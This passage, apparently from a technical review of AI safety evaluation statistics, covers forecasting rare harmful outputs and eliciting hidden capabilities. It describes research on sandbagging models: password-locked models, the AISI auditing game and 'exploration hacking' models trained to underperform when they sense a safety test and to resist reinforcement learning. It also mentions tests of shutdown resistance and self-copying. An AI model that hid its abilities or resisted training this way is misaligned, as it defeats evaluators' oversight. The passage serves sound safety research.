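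This is a serious bias for a safety test, because someone who wants to cause harm cares about the result, not the route. It appeared even though the researchers had picked tasks that suited the method. A large software project or a cyberattack usually has many possible routes, and a more capable agent is likely to find more of them. The models in this experiment are far weaker than current ones, so the bias may now be larger.

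An evaluator can reduce the risk of excluding valid routes by choosing milestones that every route must pass, such as gaining access to a particular server. Using fewer milestones also leaves fewer chances to exclude a valid route, but makes each one harder to pass. Højmark and colleagues suggest trying weighted ensemble sampling instead, which does not require runs to pass fixed milestones. Liu and colleagues have since applied this method to language models.

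### Estimating success from an expert's help

Phuong and colleagues also proposed a method for tasks that an agent cannot complete even in stages. At each step, the agent produces several possible actions and a program ranks them by how likely the model was to write them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. If the expert picks number i, the step contributes a factor of

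1/(i(i + 1))

so the first choice counts as 1/2, the second as 1/6 and the third as 1/12. Multiplying the factors for all the steps gives the estimated probability that the agent would have succeeded alone.

This *expert best-of-N* method resembles importance sampling, with the expert's choices as the altered distribution. Højmark and colleagues point out that it uses the wrong weights. The correct weight would depend on how often the agent takes a useful action by itself, but the formula uses only the chosen action's position in the list. Suppose nearly every action the agent proposes is useful, so the expert always picks the first. The agent would almost always succeed, but the estimate over ten steps would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000.

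In their experiments, the estimates were too low on all the tasks and had little connection with the actual success rates. They concluded that the method is too unreliable for safety decisions. The expert's help can still show which steps an agent cannot do, which may be useful even if nobody can convert it into a probability.

### What a failed attempt costs

When an agent can keep trying, the number of attempts it needs depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure, as well as on its probability of success in one run. In the five-stage example, an agent that has to start again after every failure needs 3,125 runs on average to complete the task. If it can save its work after each stage, it needs an average of five attempts per stage, or 25 in total. Many real tasks allow this, because an agent that has written working code or obtained a password usually still has it when the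 next step fails.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out the general formulas. If a task has k milestones, each with a small probability p of success, and the agent makes B attempts at individual milestones, the chance of completing the task is approximately

Bpᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and

(Bp)ᵏ/k! if it keeps all its progress.

The second formula applies only when Bp is also small. With four milestones, a 1% chance at each and 100 attempts, the agent's chance of completing the task is about one in a million if it has to start again each time. If it keeps its progress, it needs any four successes in 100 attempts, and the chance is 1.8%.

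They applied this to the four milestones with ten failures each. With 97.5% confidence, the chance of completing the task is at most 1% over up to 185 attempts if each failure erases all of the agent's progress, but over only ten attempts if failures erase none of it. The case where the agent keeps its progress soon becomes impractical to test as the number of attempts grows. To show that the chance is at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed trials if each failure erases all progress and about 16 million if failures erase none.

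For tasks with some save points, the important stretches are those the agent must complete without a failure. An agent with enough attempts will almost certainly get through a short stretch eventually, so failures there provide little reassurance about the whole task. As the number of attempts grows, the most efficient test uses nearly all its trials on the stretches that remain difficult, divided equally among their milestones.

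These limits still assume that there are no other routes and that success is never more likely in a real run than in the test, whatever happened earlier in the run. The second assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, since its tenth attempt at a stage may be much more likely to succeed than its first. The evaluator can test for this by letting the agent retry within one run and checking whether its success rate rises.

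Doing some complete runs also helps, even if the milestone estimate suggests that they will probably all fail. At a success rate of one in 3,125, 1,000 complete runs have only a 0.4% chance of producing three or more successes. If they do, the agent has probably found a route that the milestones left out, and reading the successful runs may show what it is.

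## Forecasting failures in a large deployment from a small test

Two prompts may both get a refusal in a test, and so add zero to a count of failures, even though one would produce a harmful response once in 100 tries and the other once in a trillion. An evaluator can estimate these probabilities without waiting for the model to fail, for example by sampling from an altered model.

Jones and colleagues use each prompt's probability of producing a failure to forecast failures in deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts tends to grow in a regular way as the set gets larger. An evaluator can measure that growth between 100 and 1,000 prompts, then extend the trend to forecast the highest probability among 100,000 or a million.

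### Three measures of deployment risk

Suppose a deployed model will receive n prompts, with per-prompt probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest of the n probabilities.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one response: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

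An evaluator can calculate all three from one curve, Q(n). One prompt in n has a probability of Q(n) or higher of producing the behaviour, so Q(1,000) is the lowest probability among the top 0.1% of prompts. Q(n) is also the forecast of the worst-query risk among n prompts. For the behaviour frequency, the evaluator finds the n at which Q(n) equals the threshold, and the frequency is 1/n. For the aggregate risk, the evaluator simulates a deployment by drawing probabilities at random from the test results, and from the forecast curve for prompts rarer than any in the test.

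### Fitting the line

The method first converts each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score has no upper or lower limit. It rises towards infinity as p approaches 1 and falls towards minus infinity as p approaches 0. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The central assumption is that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

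The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. To find a and b from m test prompts, the evaluator takes the ten highest scores, assigns the i-th highest a share of i/(m + 1), and fits the line by ordinary least squares.

By definition, one prompt in n scores above the converted value of Q(n), so the share there is 1/n. Writing ψₙ for that score gives

−ln n = aψₙ + b

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

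and converting back gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)). Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, use the same formula. The original paper appears to have the wrong sign for b in this step, which matters to anyone who copies the formula into code.

An evaluator can also extend the line by hand, because each tenfold increase in n divides −ln Q(n) by the same number. Suppose the top 1% of prompts begins at a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1% at one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, ignoring the minus sign, which is a division by 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again for each further factor of ten in n gives the rest of the table.

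| Number of prompts | Forecast of the highest per-prompt probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.22% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 45% |

Here a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5. Reversing the sign of b would change the forecast for a million prompts from 6.5% to 99.7%.

A test that sampled one response to each of 1,000 such prompts would find no failures about 99.9% of the time. In a million prompts, the same line predicts about 1.3 failures and a 73% chance of at least one, even though the worst prompt produces a failure only 6.5% of the time. Almost two thirds of the expected failures come from prompts with failure probabilities between 0.01% and 1.7%, because these far outnumber the worst prompts.

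After 1,000 trials with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, or 3,000 failures in a million uses, which is much higher than the forecast. The forecast is lower because it uses the per-prompt probabilities as well as the absence of failures. But it is a best guess that depends on the line staying straight well beyond the data, while the rule of three's limit comes with a stated confidence level.

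### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained not to refuse wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the information. The researchers removed prompts that already contained the key word of the answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared each forecast with the measured value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

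In most of these experiments, the target behaviour was one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, or a key word within it. A single run gives the exact probability that the model will produce such a sentence, so the researchers could score every prompt.

They compared the method with a *log-normal* forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and estimates the extremes from that curve, so its forecast for the most dangerous prompts depends mostly on typical ones. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

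| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, multiple-choice questions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, multiple-choice questions | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large for a safety decision. The average fell from about 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth. For worst-query forecasts more generally, they report 72%. If that covers the same forecasts as the average of 1.7, the other 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A forecast from this method is usually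 fairly close, but an evaluator cannot tell from the forecast alone whether it is one of the bad ones.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. For a safety test, it is better to forecast too high than too low.

The behaviour-frequency forecasts covered cases where hardly any test prompt had crossed the threshold, which is when an evaluator most needs a forecast. Much of the error came from which prompts happened to be in the test, since averaging the forecasts from many random test sets halved it. The log-normal method got worse with more data, probably because it assumes the wrong distribution shape and a larger sample only reduced the uncertainty in its estimates.

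In a more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 full responses to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. The average error was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 when assuming that the deployment would be no worse than the worst test prompt. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. But 100 samples cannot measure probabilities much below 1%, so this experiment mostly concerns prompts that already failed fairly often. It also extended only to 10,000 prompts.

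The multiple-choice questions asked whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. To vary the prompts, the researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives the model. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no system prompt in the test had raised the probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most. For averages and other summaries over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's choice between two options may also differ from what it does as an agent.

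A forecast can also help decide how to spend a red-teaming budget. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap model that writes many attacks with an expensive one that writes fewer, better attacks. The forecasts picked the more successful option in 63% of 223 comparisons, while always picking the option that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

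### Forecasting without a fitted line

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues object that Jones and colleagues based their forecasts on handwritten target sentences, which miss every other way of giving the same dangerous answer. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful response, and they test a simpler forecast based on those estimates.

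If F(t) is the share of test prompts with a probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ

If five of 2,300 test prompts exceed a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts does so is about 89%. The researchers randomly split their 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests into a test (30%) and a deployment (70%), and found that the formula predicted the deployment well at several thresholds.

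This is a fairly easy test of the forecast. Each request had 25 paraphrases, so the chance that none of them were in the test set was about one in 7,000. The forecast therefore had to extend to new wordings of requests in the test set, but not to new requests.

The formula also has the opposite weakness to the fitted line. If no test prompt exceeds t, then F(t) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. An evaluator can avoid this by applying the rule of three to the prompts. If none of 2,300 test prompts exceeds t, up to 0.13% of all such prompts might, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts does could be as high as 73%.

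Deployments also grow when people send the same request repeatedly. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. As in the pass@k models, they assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, which implies that every request eventually succeeds. Jones and colleagues address a different question because they vary the number of prompts rather than the number of attempts at each one.

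### How much ten scores can show

Even if the line is exactly straight, ten scores are a small sample for estimating its slope. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated that, for a deployment about 20 times the size of the test, a typical forecast is as far off as if the evaluator had misjudged the deployment's size by a factor of 25. In the worked example, the correct forecast for 20,000 prompts is 0.44%. An error of that size would raise it to 4.6% or lower it to 0.007%.

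The forecasts are also too high on average. One reason is that the method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,000 event, when on average it is somewhat rarer. Another is that fitting the shares to the scores and then solving for the score makes the forecast rise too fast as the deployment grows. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast matches the worst prompt in a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. For a deployment 1,000 times the size of the test, that factor is about 10, and for one a million times the size, it would be about 86. Jones and colleagues had also noticed that the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

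Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias when the tail is straight. Removing it would not always make the method safer, because the bias partly offsets errors that make forecasts too low. But the bias is too unpredictable to serve as a safety margin. Using more than ten scores reduces the noise but adds less extreme prompts, which may lie on a different line.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking longer ones would have required millions or billions of prompts. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses spans six orders of magnitude. They describe this as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but any error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended, and nobody has checked a forecast over that range. An evaluator with 10,000 scored prompts can run a smaller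 version of the check by forecasting from random sets of 100 to the full 10,000 and counting how often the forecast is badly wrong.

### Prompts that the test does not contain

The forecast assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that the worst kinds of prompt already appear among the ten highest scores. If one prompt in 100,000 uses an unusual trick that nearly always works, a test of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it. The line then describes only ordinary prompts, and the forecast for a million prompts will be too low.

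Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in this direction on real prompts. Using conversations labeled toxic in the WildChat collection, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all 11 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times as large as the test set. An offensive first word is a mild failure and weak evidence about the rest of the reply, but the prompts were not designed to defeat the method.

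The size of the test can also affect whether a forecast is too high or too low. In a related experiment with one of these models, the deployment always had ten times as many prompts as the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. The researchers suspect that overestimates like these occur when scores approach a ceiling and the line continues past it, but their checks were too noisy to confirm this.

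Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases. For example, if two prompts in a billion are of a new and dangerous kind, they barely change the distribution of prompts, but they will probably determine the worst-query risk in a billion uses. Comparing the average test prompt with the average real prompt therefore gives little assurance about the extremes.

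If the evaluator can justify assuming that no high score is more than K times as common in deployment as in the test, they can account for the difference by forecasting for Kn prompts instead of n. In the worked example, setting K to 10 raises the forecast for a million prompts from 6.5% to 16%. The assumption is hard to justify when attackers change their prompts in response to the model, a case that Jones and colleagues did not study. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure per-prompt probabilities after release and updating the forecast, which would at least replace the test prompts with real ones. Replaying recent conversations before release serves a similar purpose.

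Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune it so that a line through its highest scores in a small sample predicts its highest scores in a large one. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. A version that changed the model much less cut it by a factor of 4.4 in a harder form of the game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They looked for this in full replies from their 4-billion-parameter models and found no leaks after training.

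### Why the forecast can never be "never"

The fitted line always slopes the same way, so the forecast score keeps rising as n increases, and the probability climbs towards 1. For a large enough deployment, the method predicts that some prompt will produce the target behaviour 99% of the time. It would predict this even for a model that could not exceed 1% on any prompt, because the formula cannot represent such a ceiling.

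The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, and the straight line corresponds to the *Gumbel* type. Jones and colleagues chose this type partly by comparing drawing more prompts to training a language model for longer, where the logarithm of the average error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. The analogy makes a straight line plausible but does not rule out the other two types.

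A more general formula covers all three types. If one prompt in n₀ scores above u, then

ψₙ = u + (σ/ξ)[(n/n₀)^ξ − 1]

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. As ξ approaches zero, this becomes the straight line. If ξ is positive, the scores rise faster than the line. If it is negative, they approach a ceiling of u − σ/ξ. All three curves in the table pass through the two measured points of the worked example.

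| Shape ξ | Worst of a million prompts | Worst of a billion prompts | Highest possible | Expected failures in a billion responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.42% | 0.81% | 1.0% | 500 |
| 0 | 6.5% | 45% | 100% | 1,300 |
| 0.2 | 71% | over 99.9% | 100% | 8,000 |

Ten scores are far too few to choose between these shapes. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses the standard result that an estimate of ξ from k high scores has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. With ten scores and a true ξ of 0, the standard error is about 0.32, which is larger than the gap between neighbouring rows of the table. An 80% chance of telling ξ = −0.2 from ξ = 0 requires about 200 scores above the threshold, or 20,000 prompts if the threshold is set at the top 1%.

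Larger samples can mislead too. Zhou measured the toxicity of responses from four openly available models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. For another model, the estimate of ξ was 1.2 with a threshold at the top 5% of scores, which would mean a very heavy tail, and −1.0 at the top 1%, which would mean a firm ceiling. This happened because the toxicity classifier's scores cannot exceed 1 and many toxic responses scored just below that. After a transformation that removed the limit, the estimate was −0.18. These results show that an apparent ceiling can come from the scoring method, but Zhou studied the toxicity of single responses, so they do not show which shape per-prompt probabilities have.

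Even a ceiling on each prompt's failure probability would not rule out the behaviour. In the first row of the table, no prompt has more than a 1% chance of causing a failure, yet a billion responses would still contain about 500 failures. The expected number of failures varies much less between the rows than the worst-query risk does, because most failures come from prompts only moderately rarer than those in the test. A forecast of total failures is therefore easier to defend than a forecast of the worst prompt's risk, as long as the deployment contains no kind of prompt that the test lacked.

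## Testing for ability by trying hard to bring the behaviour out

An upper limit or a forecast applies to a particular mix of inputs. To find out whether a model can produce the target behaviour at all, an evaluator can stop sampling typical inputs and try anything that might work, including better prompts, repeated attempts, tools and further training. Researchers call this *elicitation*.

One confirmed success shows that the model has the ability, but not how often the behaviour would occur in real use, because the evaluator chose conditions that made it likely. A failure is harder to interpret. How strongly it suggests that the model lacks the ability depends on how likely the effort was to succeed if the model did have it. The rule of three does not apply, because the attempts are not random draws from a distribution of inputs.

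The invented model that knows a dangerous procedure almost always refuses to give it. If the evaluator removes the refusals, half of its responses give the procedure correctly, and ten trials have a 99.9% chance of at least one success. Removing refusals makes no difference for the model that has to guess 20 details.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do well. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself, as a French dictionary would in a test of translating French words. The definition of possessing a capability leaves out abilities that a model shows only after further training.

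### Models built to hide an ability

To find out how well an elicitation method works, researchers need models that have an ability but don't show it. Greenblatt and colleagues built some by *password-locking*, which means training a model to answer like a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. They measured each model's real ability with the password, and how much of that ability a method recovered without it. The models had about seven billion parameters, and the tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining bugs and answering multiple-choice questions.

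The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners set up a harder test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two models were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a weaker model on most tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other three were honest, but two of those had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages mid-answer.

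The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. They were also 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of the weak model they were using as their honest reference, with extra layers that did nothing. These layers made it look larger, so its ordinary mistakes seemed suspicious. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly.

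### Prompts, repeated attempts and tools

Better prompts are the easiest method to try and the weakest. They can reveal an ability that depends on the wording of a question or the format of the answer, but a model may underperform with every prompt the evaluator tries. Taylor and colleagues report that the auditors tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts. With these prompts, Cedar improved less than two of the honest models did. Some prompts that should have been useless, such as Bible verses, helped honest models as much as sensible prompts did, so the auditors could not tell what a rise in the score meant.

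Making many attempts can reveal an ability that a model uses successfully only occasionally. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used this method, among others, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* when OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. Someone searching public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts in private, but an attacker on a live system would risk being noticed. The number of attempts in a test should therefore depend on which threat the evaluator is testing for.

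Testers who use repeated attempts also need a way to recognise a successful one. In a hacking exercise they can check whether the solver has found a hidden piece of text. Multiple-choice biology questions have no such check, so Wallace and colleagues had to take the most common of several answers, which did not improve the score.

Giving a model tools can reveal abilities that it has no way to use in a plain chat, but only if it uses them. Web browsing helped gpt-oss with biology but not with hacking, where the model did not try to browse in 74% of runs and found something useful in only 4%. The result also depends on the *scaffolding*, the software that runs the model as an agent, keeps track of its progress and may divide the work among several copies. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolding and acknowledge that more elaborate versions improved results in other studies.

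### Removing refusals

The released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, while human experts score about 20%. The zero came entirely from refusals, so it did not show that the model lacked the knowledge. Wallace and colleagues trained a version by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell almost to zero. After further training on biology, that version scored higher than the experts.

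Removing refusals made little difference to the hacking scores because gpt-oss had never refused those exercises. Checking the refusal rate first is an easy way to see whether removing refusals could reveal any hidden ability.

Training a model not to refuse can also fail to expose one that attempts a task and does it badly on purpose. When the auditors in the AISI contest tried this training, refusals almost disappeared, but neither Cedar nor Oak did any better at the tasks they were sandbagging on, and scores on most tasks fell. Taylor and colleagues note that this kind of training had worked on password-locked models in earlier studies, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues, and suggest that those studies often used training data closer to the test questions.

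### Training on correct examples

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce correct answers written by someone else. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a single example was often enough to recover most of a hidden ability when the answers were long, as in coding. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter contains much less information than a worked solution.

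Training on one subject often recovered ability in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. Examples from a subject that was not locked worked less well.

The quality of the examples also mattered. When the examples came from a model that was often wrong, the locked models outperformed that model but did worse than they did with the password, however many examples they saw. This is worrying for tests of the most capable models, because nobody may be able to write good examples of tasks beyond human experts.

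In the AISI contest, training on one correct example of a task fully restored both sandbagging models' performance on that task. The auditors finally caught Cedar this way. They trained Oak on reasoning and ordinary coding, but its hacking did not improve, and they missed it because they ran out of time to train it on a hacking exercise. Taylor and colleagues did that afterwards. Cedar, which underperformed on nearly everything, improved at hacking after training on a science question. Training a model only on harmless tasks could therefore fail to reveal a dangerous ability that the model hides selectively.

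### Reinforcement learning

If nobody can write correct examples but a program can recognise a correct answer, evaluators can use *reinforcement learning*. The model makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. This can raise a very low success rate to a high one, but only if the model already succeeds occasionally. If every attempt gets the same score, the scores don't indicate what to change.

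Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of success at each attempt. A training run with 100,000 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no successes, in which case the model learns nothing about the task. If the chance is one in 10,000, the model will probably succeed a few times and learn from those successes. Rewards for partial progress can help if the task has stages that a program can check.

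Greenblatt and colleagues found that the success of reinforcement learning depended on how the locked models behaved beforehand. It recovered most of the hidden coding ability when the models' ordinary answers were sometimes right. It did worse in maths, where the locked models imitated a weak model that hardly ever solved a problem, and it failed when the locked model produced random text.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested models deliberately trained to resist. The models, built from Qwen3-14B, did badly when a prompt contained a sign of a safety test and normally otherwise. On a coding benchmark, the original model passed about 65% of the tests, while a resisting one passed about 20% when the sign was present. Reinforcement learning doubled or tripled the scores of weakly trained resisters but left those of strongly trained ones flat. On biology questions,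 a resisting model became less accurate during training, even though it was rewarded for correct answers.

Fine-tuning on correct examples then removed the resistance quickly, in ten training steps on the biology questions and about 100 on the coding benchmark, even for the strongly trained models. The coding examples came from a smaller, four-billion-parameter model, with the poor answers filtered out, so their source did not have to be as able as the model under test. Jang and colleagues call this fine-tuning test a sanity check, because an evaluator looking for a dangerous ability may not have complete examples of it.

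So far, these experiments mainly show that a flat training curve can have two causes: the model lacks the ability, or it makes too few successful attempts to learn from. They don't show that ordinary models resist training. When Jang and colleagues only instructed a model to do badly on the coding benchmark, reinforcement learning recovered much of its performance within 150 steps. But they also found that leading models sometimes reason about holding back during training when they know enough about how the training works.

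Other methods give conflicting evidence about which cause is responsible. Random changes to a model's parameters normally make it worse, so an improvement suggests that something had been suppressing its performance. Jang and colleagues saw such an improvement in their coding model. In the AISI contest models, however, scores tended to rise a little whether or not the model was sandbagging on the task. Reading outputs also gave mixed results. A monitor could tell Jang and colleagues' resisting models from weaker honest ones, but the AISI auditors found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

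### Worst-case fine-tuning before a release

Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot stop anyone from retraining it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train the model to use a web browser for biology tasks and a terminal for hacking tasks.

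The biology training helped considerably, partly by removing refusals. The retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill.

The hacking training achieved little. Scores on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error. Training on another model's successful solutions and choosing the best of several possible actions at each step added no more than four percentage points. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. The most common mistakes were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches too soon.

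According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, that level means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI released the original model.

This is much better evidence than a set of refused prompts, because the researchers tried hard to prove the model dangerous and stated their budget. But they did not try some promising options. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and contained no examples of undiscovered weaknesses in real software. They also did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker who filled these gaps might get further.

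### Teaching an ability or revealing it

If a model can do something dangerous only after further training, the training may have taught it the ability. This happened in the AISI contest, where one task was to win or draw at noughts and crosses against a program that always played the same way. A single example contained a sequence of moves that won every time, and most of the models, including honest ones, scored close to 100% after training on it.

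In other cases, the training probably didn't teach the model the ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a locked model on one coding solution, it then solved hundreds of other problems. One solution can't contain the answers to all of those, so the model must have had most of the necessary knowledge already.

Many results have more than one cause. One example raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. The password lock therefore explains less than half of the improvement. The rest may be new skill, or ability that the model already had but had never shown for ordinary reasons, such as using its tools poorly.

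Ordinary underperformance seems to be common. The weak reference model, which was not hiding anything, gained ten points on a set of reasoning tests after training on one example, and gained just as much when that example was a coding problem. Training on a coding problem is unlikely to have taught it to reason about other subjects, but may have led it to answer more carefully.

It is hard to use training to catch a model that is sandbagging, because an honest model's score may rise too. Finding out what the model can do is easier, since an ability counts whether the model was hiding it or had just never shown it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus for now more on removing any sandbagging through training than on detecting it.

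To tell whether training taught a model an ability or revealed one it already had, an evaluator can give the same training to a comparable model known to lack the ability. Suppose the model under test succeeds at 60% of tasks after ten examples, and the comparison model needs 5,000 to do as well. Ten examples were not enough to teach the skill, so the first model probably had it already. If both models need about 5,000 examples, the training probably taught them the skill.

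A small difference is less informative. Greenblatt and colleagues compared tiny models locked from the start of training with similar models locked afterwards. Both kinds had the hidden ability, but the models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. A fourfold difference can therefore come from how an ability is hidden, and only a much larger one is good evidence that one model has the ability and the other doesn't.

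A suitable comparison model may be hard to find. A smaller model probably lacks the ability but may also learn everything more slowly, which would make the model under test look as if it already had the ability. A better choice is a model of similar size and general skill that was trained on little material about the subject. The evaluator can check that the two models learn an unrelated new skill at the same speed.

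Choosing a training checkpoint by its test score can also create an apparent gain. In the AISI contest, the auditors trained for many rounds and kept the checkpoint with the highest test score. If ten checkpoints each have a true score of 50% and their errors are independent, the highest score on a 100-question test will be about 58% on average. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and scoring it on another avoids this.

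How much the distinction matters depends on what kind of access people will have to the model. An ability that takes 5,000 training examples to create does not make the model riskier to release if people can only send it prompts. If they can download and retrain it, the risk depends on whether they could get those examples.

### Positive controls

A failed attempt at elicitation is strong evidence only if the same attempt would have succeeded on a model with the ability. An evaluator can measure this with a *positive control*, a model known to have the ability. Kaur expresses the evidence in terms of two rates. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds on a capable model, and q₀ the chance that it appears to succeed on an incapable one, for example because the judge makes a mistake or the training teaches the skill. After one failed campaign, the odds that the model is capable are multiplied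 by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

If trying hard to bring the behaviour out works on nine in ten models capable of it and never on an incapable one, a failure is a tenth as likely with a capable model as with an incapable one. A failure therefore divides the odds that the model has the ability by ten. An evaluator who had put the chance of the ability at 50% would lower it to about 9%.

The difference between the two rates matters more than the success rate itself. The table shows examples, and Kaur chose the rates in the second and third for illustration.

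| Success on capable models (q₁) | Apparent success on incapable models (q₀) | One failure divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 10 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 2 |
| 20% | 0% | 1.25 |

A campaign to bring out a behaviour is very efficient when its result depends strongly on whether the model has the ability. Suppose a campaign succeeds 90% of the time when the model has the ability and 10% of the time when it doesn't. By Kaur's calculation, one unsuccessful campaign is as strong evidence that the model lacks the ability as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts are that its failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000.

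The third row could describe a training method that teaches the skill to nearly any model. If such training fails to produce the behaviour, that is little evidence about whether the model already had the ability. But it does show that this amount of training was not enough, which may be what a company most needs to know when deciding whether to publish the weights.

The success rate on controls is itself uncertain. If a campaign succeeds on nine controls out of ten, the true rate could be as low as 61% with 95% confidence. At that rate a failure divides the odds by only 2.5, and the evaluator's 50% falls to 28%. More controls narrow the range:

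| Successes on controls | Lower limit on q₁ | One failure divides the odds by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 22% | 1.3 |
| 9 of 10 | 61% | 2.5 |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 3.9 |
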